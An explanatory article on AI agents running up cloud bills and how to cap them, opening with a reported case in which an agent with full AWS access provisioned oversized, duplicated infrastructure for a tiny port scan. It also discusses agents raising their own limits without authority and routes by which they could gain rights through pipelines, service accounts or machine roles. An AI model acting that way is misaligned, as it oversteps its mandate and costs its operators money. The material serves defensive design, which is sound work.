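In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a $6,531.30 AWS bill in about a day, largely by creating resources it didn't need. Lan Tian, a network engineer, documented the case, and InfoQ reported it.

The agent's task was to port-scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the routing systems that large internet providers use. A port scan tries to connect to a network's addresses to find out which services answer. Most members take part from small rented servers, so the scan needed very little computing power. People in the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done it.

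The operator gave the agent a deadline and full access to an AWS account. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failures, and decided it needed five machines with 48 vCPUs and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth each, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. One of those machines alone would have exceeded the planned bandwidth.

The agent described this infrastructure in a CloudFormation template and applied the template repeatedly, which created duplicate stacks, each with its own machines. It presumably gave each stack a new name, because applying an unchanged template to an existing stack has no effect, and AWS doesn't allow two stacks with the same name in one Region.

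The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card. Billing data can lag usage by up to 24 hours, so a budget alert might not have arrived much sooner. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29 percent of the original.

InfoQ doesn't break down the bill, so it isn't clear how much of it came from the duplicates. At the 5 cents per vCPU per hour assumed earlier, five 48-vCPU machines cost $12 an hour, or $288 a day. The bill was nearly 23 times that, so either many copies were running or something else cost a lot. Data traffic could be the cause. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, sending data out of AWS at the planned 20 gigabits per second costs $450 an hour, so a single stack would reach $6,531 in under 15 hours.

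The agent, not an autoscaler, caused this by provisioning the same resources several times. Nothing in the account of the case suggests that a rising metric made any group grow. A maximum group size would not have helped, because if the template had capped each stack at five machines, every copy would have stayed within that limit.

An account-wide vCPU quota would have stopped the duplicate stacks. Each stack needs 5 × 48 = 240 vCPUs, so a quota of 256 would have allowed the first but left only 16 vCPUs, too few for even one machine from a second. With a quota of 64, the first stack would have failed too, because only one of its five machines could have started. By default, CloudFormation then deletes what it has created for that stack. A vCPU quota doesn't limit network traffic, though, so a smaller scan could still have run up data charges.

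According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen one small server, but it would have had the same unlimited access, so the operator would still have been relying on its judgement. The DN42 community banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

### How often agents raise their own limits

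It is hard to say how often an agent raises a limit that blocks its task. The two incidents above aren't examples, because the DN42 agent had full access to the account and Kiro used permissions its engineer already had.

Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. Those blocks cover harmful or unauthorised actions in general, so attempts to raise a limit can be at most a fraction of them. The rate is also weak evidence about agents elsewhere, which may have no monitor and less careful instructions.

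Even a low rate of unauthorised increases can matter. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent hits a limit once a day, and agents raise the limit without authority one time in a hundred, that makes ten unauthorised increases a day. The higher limits stay in place after the agents have finished.

Amazon, however, told reporters that it had not seen signs that mistakes were more common with AI tools than without them, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that default. Amazon sells these tools, and its statement concerns mistakes in general, not limits. The default does matter, because a person can refuse when an agent has to ask before raising a quota.

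Anyone trying to measure the rate would also have to decide which increases to count. An agent repairing an overloaded service may raise its maximum from 10 replicas to 20 because customers are getting errors, and an on-call engineer would probably do the same. The HPA's ScalingLimited condition also suggests this change. Raising the maximum to 1,000 because 10 wasn't enough is a mistake, even if the agent had permission to change it.

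### Limits that belong to another identity

Operators can let an agent deploy software and still cap its total resource use. The cap has to sit at a level above the one the agent controls and belong to an identity the agent can't use, and the platform has to check it whenever someone submits a change.

Kubernetes has built-in "edit" and "admin" roles that let an agent deploy workloads and change autoscalers in a namespace, but not change the namespace's resource quota. A platform team can therefore control the quota while agents deploy and scale workloads within it. At half a core per pod, a 50-core quota limits the 20 test copies of a service to 100 pods in total, instead of 2,000.

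When a workload reaches the quota, Kubernetes still accepts new Deployments and autoscalers but refuses to create more pods. Because this leaves no pods waiting for a machine, the node autoscaler doesn't rent more machines. With a limit on nodes, pods are created but stay pending until there is room.

An agent can easily get around a quota that limits only processor requests, even by accident. If it cuts each pod's request from 0.5 core to 0.05, a 50-core quota allows 1,000 pods instead of 100. The quota should also limit memory, GPUs and the number of pods. Lowering a quota doesn't remove pods that are already running, so it won't stop a runaway workload.

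Kubernetes permissions control who may edit an autoscaler but not which values they may choose. Whoever can raise maxReplicas from 10 to 12 can also raise it to 10,000. An admission policy, a rule that Kubernetes applies to each change before saving it, can refuse any autoscaler with a maximum above 50. The policy checks each object separately, so the namespace quota is still necessary. Without the quota, an agent could create 20 autoscalers with a maximum of 50 each, or delete the autoscaler and set the number of replicas directly.

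On AWS, a company can give agents their own account within its organisation. The management account then sets service control policies, which limit what anyone in the agents' account can do, including its administrators. These policies don't restrict the management account, so no agent should run there. InfoQ recommends policies that deny large machine types, along with alerts on the log entries for new machines and new stacks. These entries appear within minutes, long before the cost appears on the bill.

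Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the $14,000 case, argues that restricting an agent to small machines limits the damage it can do. The protection is partial because the agent can still launch many small machines. Blocking 48-vCPU machines would have stopped the DN42 template as written, but the agent could have got the same 240 vCPUs from 30 machines with 8 vCPUs each. The account therefore also needs a quota on total vCPUs and a policy that denies agents permission to request quota increases.

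With a quota of 64 vCPUs, the agents' account can then spend at most $3.20 an hour on these machines in one Region, or about $77 a day. The quota applies separately in each Region, so five Regions would allow $384 a day. A policy that denies access to the Regions the company doesn't use prevents spending there.

Agents can also reach a limit indirectly, through something with more rights than they have. Three routes are easy to overlook:

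- A deployment pipeline applies whatever is in a code repository, often with administrator rights. If the quota's settings are in the same repository as the application, an agent that can merge its own changes can raise the quota without any cloud permissions. The settings need their own repository, or a rule that the platform team must approve changes to those files.
- In Kubernetes, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run them under any service account there. (A service account is an identity for programs.) If one of those accounts can change quotas, an agent can use it by starting a pod.
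- On AWS, an agent that may attach a role to a new virtual machine can give the machine more rights than the agent has, then run commands on it.

Peer review helps when agents create scaled resources, but reviewers need to see the total that all services could request. If an agent proposes an eleventh service with a maximum of 100 replicas, the reviewer sees a new file with an ordinary limit. An automatic check could add up maxReplicas × request for every service in the repository and show the new total next to the old one.

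Separate ownership also slows down legitimate changes. If a payment service reaches its limit at three in the morning, an agent that can't raise the limit has to wake someone up. An operator can reduce these calls by letting the agent raise the limit within a set range. For a service that needs 20 replicas on its busiest day, the agent might be allowed to set the maximum as high as 40, while the namespace quota allows 60 pods for this service and its test copies together. The agent can then provide twice the busiest day's capacity without asking, and any further increase has to wait for the team that owns the quota.

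## How much is spent before a runaway is stopped, and how to set a cap

Even when another team owns the cap, someone has to choose its value. In the last example, the maximum of 40 replicas was based on the service's busiest day. To work out what a runaway could cost under that maximum, the team also needs to know the price of each replica and how long the runaway would last before someone stopped it.

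### The exposure formula

Exposure is the money that can be spent between the start of a runaway and the moment it stops. If a cap limits the number of copies, spending per hour can't exceed the cap times the hourly price of one copy. Multiplying by the length of the runaway gives

exposure = cap × unit price × (time to notice + time to stop)

A replica or concurrency cap limits only the rate of spending, so the total still depends on how long the runaway lasts. Forty replicas at 10 cents an hour each cost at most $4 if someone stops them within an hour, and $2,880 if they run for 30 days. Stopping a runaway in half the time reduces the maximum spend as much as halving the cap, without taking capacity away from customers.

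AWS charges $0.0000166667 per gigabyte of memory per second for Lambda on x86 processors, or 6 cents per gigabyte-hour. The table shows what a function costs if it reaches its cap and stays there. The last column covers the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Concurrent environments | Memory each | Per hour | Per day | Per weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (default pool) | 1 GB | $60 | $1,440 | $3,780 |
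| 1,000 (default pool) | 10 GB | $600 | $14,400 | $37,800 |
| 20 (reservation) | 1 GB | $1.20 | $29 | $76 |
| 20 (reservation) | 10 GB | $12 | $288 | $756 |

Lambda's free monthly allowance of 400,000 gigabyte-seconds makes almost no difference to the cost of a runaway, because a full pool at 1 GB uses it up in less than seven minutes.

Request fees, at 20 cents per million requests, add about $17 a day for a full pool of one-second calls. Very short calls can cost more in fees than in memory. If each call takes 10 milliseconds and arrives asynchronously, the pool could handle 100,000 calls a second, which would add $1,728 a day in fees.

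The largest cost is often the services the function calls. Suppose each request makes one 30-second call to a language model, and each call costs one cent. A full pool then makes about 33 calls a second, which cost $1,200 an hour, twenty times the price of the memory at 1 GB. Even with the reservation of 20, model calls would cost about $576 a day. If Milkie Way had counted only the price of its Cloud Run instances, it would have underestimated its exposure by a factor of about 30, because nearly the whole bill came from database reads.

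### How long it takes to notice

Billing data is the slowest of the common signals. AWS's cost figures can run a day behind, as in the DN42 case, and InfoQ reports that budget alerts use the same figures. AWS's activity log records new machines and calls to models on Bedrock within minutes.

| Signal | Delay | Spent meanwhile at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda's concurrency metric, with an alarm after 5 minutes of high readings | about 5 minutes | $5 |
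| Activity log entry for a new machine | minutes | $5, if it takes 5 minutes |
| Gemini project spending cap | about 10 minutes | $10 |
| AWS billing data and budget alerts | up to 24 hours | $1,440 |
| Google Cloud's billing dashboard, as developers described it in August 2025 | up to 48 hours | $2,880 |

The 48-hour figure comes from developers' complaints that PPC Land (2026) collected during a billing fault. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the delay is usually within a day but can exceed 24 hours.

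The two fast AWS signals, Lambda concurrency and the activity log, cover different runaways. A Lambda function that grows from 4 environments to 1,000 starts no machines in the customer's account, so it won't trigger an alarm on new machines. The team needs an alarm on concurrency, which AWS reports in real time for each function and for the whole account. If an agent starts large machines of its own, Lambda's metrics don't change, and the team could spot the runaway early only in the activity log.

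The thieves spent the $14,000 through the stolen Bedrock key in a single day, or about $583 an hour if they spent it evenly. At that rate, alerting someone and stopping the spending within ten minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $97. A budget alert could easily have arrived after all the money was gone. AWS also lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as a policy that blocks further use, but one practitioner cited by InfoQ warns that a burst can run for hours before such an action takes effect.

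InfoQ also quotes Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect, who says thieves want these keys because they can sell calls to a good language model immediately. The theft therefore reaches its full rate almost at once, whereas thieves who steal computing capacity have to set up machines and use them for something like mining cryptocurrency before they earn money.

Expensive mistakes on authorised jobs can take even longer to notice, since nothing about the access looks wrong. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon's staff had picked an expensive model by default and left the guardrails off. Anthropic's smaller Haiku model costs a third as much as the one they used, so the same number of tokens would still have cost about $600,000. Switching to a cheaper model therefore can't replace a limit on time or calls.

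A fast alarm is of little use if it goes to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday. The time to notice a runaway includes the wait until a person or program acts on the alarm, and for a small company at the weekend, that wait usually matters more than the provider's delay.

### How long it takes to stop

Setting a Lambda function's reserved concurrency to zero stops it from starting new work, but requests already running continue until they finish or time out. If 1,000 of them are stuck and the timeout is 15 minutes, they can cost another $15 with 1 GB of memory each, or $150 with 10 GB. A long timeout therefore increases the time it takes to stop a runaway as well as its concurrency.

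The stop should include the trigger, because messages left in the queue start the work again as soon as the operator lifts the limit.

A concurrency metric that falls to zero is better evidence that a stop has worked than the bill is, because charges for earlier use can keep appearing for a day. The bill can also be wrong. In August 2025, a fault in Google's billing system charged Gemini customers for images they had never generated. According to PPC Land, one developer deleted every API key and saw the charges grow by another $200 within 20 minutes.

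### Caps that count money

A spending cap limits the total directly, so a team doesn't have to guess how long a runaway would last. None of the three large clouds, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, lets every paying customer set one firm cap on everything in an account, though each offers a narrower option.

| Cap | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | one project, and up to 10 projects per customer | AWS is still releasing it to a limited number of customers |
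| Google Cloud spending cap | one service in one project | available for four services, without virtual machines or databases |
| Gemini tier cap | all Gemini API use on a billing account | rises automatically with payments |
| Azure spending limit | a subscription that comes with free credit | always equals the credit, and pay-as-you-go customers can't have one |

Azure's spending limit works only for people trying out the service. According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, a customer with $200 of free credit can't spend more than that or choose a different limit. To move to pay-as-you-go pricing, the customer has to remove the limit.

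AWS comes closest to offering a spending cap on a whole account. In its new sign-up process, which AWS opened gradually to new customers in September 2026, spending caps apply to projects. Each project is one AWS account plus settings for sharing it, as Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) explains, so a customer with a single project gets a cap on the whole account. The minimum cap is $20 a month. When spending reaches the cap, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources until the owner raises the amount.

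AWS also offers three optional controls that act earlier. About seven days before a project would reach its limit, AWS can block new resources, which also keeps autoscalers from adding machines. It can pause idle resources about five days before the limit and the most expensive active ones about four days before. These controls suit gradual overspending, but a full Lambda pool at $60 an hour would use up a $100 limit in 100 minutes, too quickly for controls timed in days to help.

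The owner can't always set the AWS limit as low as they want. AWS estimates likely spending from the current month and the resources now running, and if the previous month's activity was high, that becomes the minimum. A company that had a $5,000 runaway in March may not be able to set a $200 limit in April.

AWS's guide gives no figure for how far spending can overshoot before the pause takes effect. Google's caps use estimated costs, and Nambi says they trigger within minutes for AI services. Requests already in progress run to completion. Customers pay for any overshoot, so Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The estimates ignore discounts, so a customer with a 20 percent discount and a $100 cap would be paused after about $80 of actual charges.

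If someone manually lifts Google's cap to restart a service it has paused, and doesn't also raise the amount, spending is uncapped until the next month. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps.

Checking a budget before each call would remove most of the delay. AWS announced such a feature for AI models in December 2026. Amazon Bedrock Gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the check happens "before a request ever gets to the model". A runaway could then exceed its budget only by the cost of calls already in progress. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) describes the gateway as still in gated preview, so few companies can use it yet. Per-user budgets also help when ordinary use grows faster than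 planned. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what each employee could spend.

An automatic stop that relies on billing data can also trigger by mistake. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AWS customers who normally paid tens of dollars a month saw estimated bills in the billions. AWS traced the error to a wrong unit price in its estimates, and actual charges were unaffected. An automatic stop based on those estimates would have shut down healthy systems. AWS publishes an open-source tool that can stop or delete resources when spending crosses a threshold, but by default it only sends a reminder, so it doesn't cap spending unless the customer changes that setting.

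### From a budget to settings

Suppose a company uses agents to read incoming contracts. The contracts wait in a queue, and the Kubernetes HPA starts pods to process them, with one agent in each pod. On a normal working day, 200 contracts arrive and each takes 15 minutes, or 50 pod-hours in total. The busiest hour needs 10 pods. The company decides that a runaway may cost at most $500.

Each pod requests 1.5 vCPU, so five fit on an 8-vCPU machine. At the machine price assumed earlier, 40 cents an hour, each pod's compute costs 8 cents an hour. The agent in each pod also makes six model calls a minute at one cent each, which adds $3.60 an hour. A pod therefore costs $3.68 an hour, and a normal day costs $184.

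If nobody looks at the system over the weekend, the budget allows

500 ÷ (3.68 × 63) ≈ 2 pods

Two pods can't handle the busiest hour. The company could instead allow 20 pods, twice what that hour needs, and shorten the time. Twenty pods cost $73.60 an hour, so someone or something has to stop them within about 6.8 hours. The company chooses these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| maxReplicas | 20 |
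| Largest size of the node group | 4 machines with 8 vCPU |
| Growth | 1 pod per minute |
| Model calls for the whole project | 120 per minute |
| Limits on one agent run | 30 minutes and 180 model calls |
| Attempts per contract | 3, then a person takes over |
| Alarm on use | 100 pod-hours within any 24 hours |
| Automatic stop | 1 hour after an alarm that nobody answers |
| Alarm on new resources | any new machine outside the group, workload, function or stack |

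The limit on model calls keeps the unit price accurate. Without it, the same number of pods would cost almost ten times as much as the company had calculated if an agent made ten calls in parallel. Calls also cost more as the context gets longer, so a limit on tokens per minute would be stricter. The node group keeps the cost of the machines at $1.60 an hour even if an agent raises each pod's request from 1.5 to 7 vCPU, because only four pods would then fit and the rest would wait.

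The limits on a single run deal with a small, persistent runaway. One agent stuck in a loop from Friday evening to Monday morning costs about $232 and never comes near 20 pods. With the limits, it costs less than $2 per attempt, and after three attempts the contract goes to a person.

Limiting growth to one pod a minute saves only about $12 in a runaway that reaches all 20 pods. It is more useful against short bursts, such as a few hundred tiny tasks that one pod could clear in minutes.

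The alarm counts pod-hours because a count of pods would miss a runaway that stays at 10 pods, which looks like a busy hour. At 20 pods, the alarm goes off after five hours at the latest. If the person on call doesn't answer within an hour, a program scales the replicas to zero, and the agents get up to 30 minutes to finish the contracts they are reading. By then the pods have used at most 130 pod-hours, which cost $478, including any normal work that day.

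This setup still lets through a slow runaway on weekdays. Two extra pods running around the clock cost $177 a day and add 48 pod-hours to the normal 50, for a total of 98, just under the threshold. Someone has to check the daily total each morning, or the company also needs a monthly cap on model spending. At weekends, when no contracts arrive, the company can lower the threshold to 10 pod-hours and catch the same two pods within five hours.

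None of the figures covers a second workload, so the list includes an alarm on new resources. If the agents can deploy software, the namespace also needs a quota that they can't change.

The company should test the stop before it needs it, measure the time from triggering the stop to the end of the last model call, and include that time in the formula. A test may also reveal faults that are hard to foresee, such as that the program's permission to change the workload has expired, or that a deployment tool ends the pause by reapplying an old file with a replica count.

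The same method works for Lambda. Over an unwatched weekend, $500 allows a reserved concurrency of 132 at 1 GB, or 13 at 10 GB, if the function makes no paid calls. If each environment also makes $3.60 worth of model calls an hour, the 1 GB limit drops to 2, the same as for the pods.

### What tight caps cost

A low cap makes it easier for an attacker to cause an outage. Suppose a thumbnail function takes three seconds per picture. An attacker can fill a reservation of 20 concurrent executions with about 7 requests a second, but needs about 333 a second to fill the default pool of 1,000. If the attacker sends ten times as many requests as the small reservation can handle, roughly nine in ten customers get an error.

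Spending caps have the same weakness, and the outage can last longer. In the tests of hostile tools described earlier, the most expensive session cost $3.40. Thirty such sessions on the first of the month would exhaust a $100 monthly cap, and real customers would have no service for the rest of the month unless someone lifted the cap. Legitimate traffic can also exhaust the cap because, as Help Net Security points out, it draws on the same budget.

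A stop can destroy work too. Lambda eventually rejects the asynchronous events that it is holding back, and agents that a program shuts down mid-task have to start again at full price. When AWS pauses the most expensive resources in a project, it terminates virtual machines after saving copies of their disks. It also deletes any fine-tuned Bedrock model that the company runs on reserved capacity, so the company has to train the model again. After a project has been paused for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes its data.

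### Headroom or a hard limit

Reliability engineers argue for headroom, which is capacity beyond the expected peak. If one of a service's three zones fails, the other two each need 50 percent more machines. A retry storm can double the load, and a mention on television can more than double it. A cap set close to normal use turns each of these events into an outage. These engineers can also point out that providers often reduce or waive runaway bills, as Google did for Milkie Way and Davies, while customers who leave during an outage may never come back.

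*The Sky's the Limit* (2023) makes a related case against account-wide spending limits, partly because they disrupt users and the right amount is hard to find. AWS seems to share part of this concern, since it designed its spend limits for experiments, learning and test systems and recommends them in production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

The developer Simon Willison disagrees and wants hard caps to be the default on nearly everything. According to Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, Willison's reason is that coding assistants make it very easy to start software that calls paid services and very easy not to notice what it is doing. Nobody is watching a test that an agent started on Friday afternoon, whereas reliability engineers can assume that someone is watching a payment service even at three in the morning.

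A rough calculation can often show whether a cap is worth having. Suppose a cap would trip by mistake twice a year and stop a service for three hours each time. If the service earns $1,000 an hour, the mistakes cost $6,000 a year. Suppose also that without the cap, 20 agent pods would run unwatched for one weekend every two years. At $4,637 per weekend for all 20 pods, that comes to about $2,300 a year, so the cap costs more than it saves. If the service earns $100 an hour, the mistakes cost $600 a year and the cap is clearly worth having. The break-even point is about $390 an hour. The company has to guess how often each event will happen, but in many cases the two costs differ enough that a poor guess doesn't change the answer.

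A high maximum with an alarm well below it suits services where each replica earns far more than it costs and an engineer is on call. Suppose a web shop takes $5,000 an hour and runs on machines costing $2 an hour. If extra replicas add only the cost of processor time, the shop would lose more in ten minutes of refused orders than it would spend running at ten times its normal capacity for a whole day. Hard limits suit work that can wait, services that make a paid model call for every request, and companies with nobody on call at night. The contract readers meet all three conditions at the weekend, so an automatic stop would do little more than delay the start of work on Monday.
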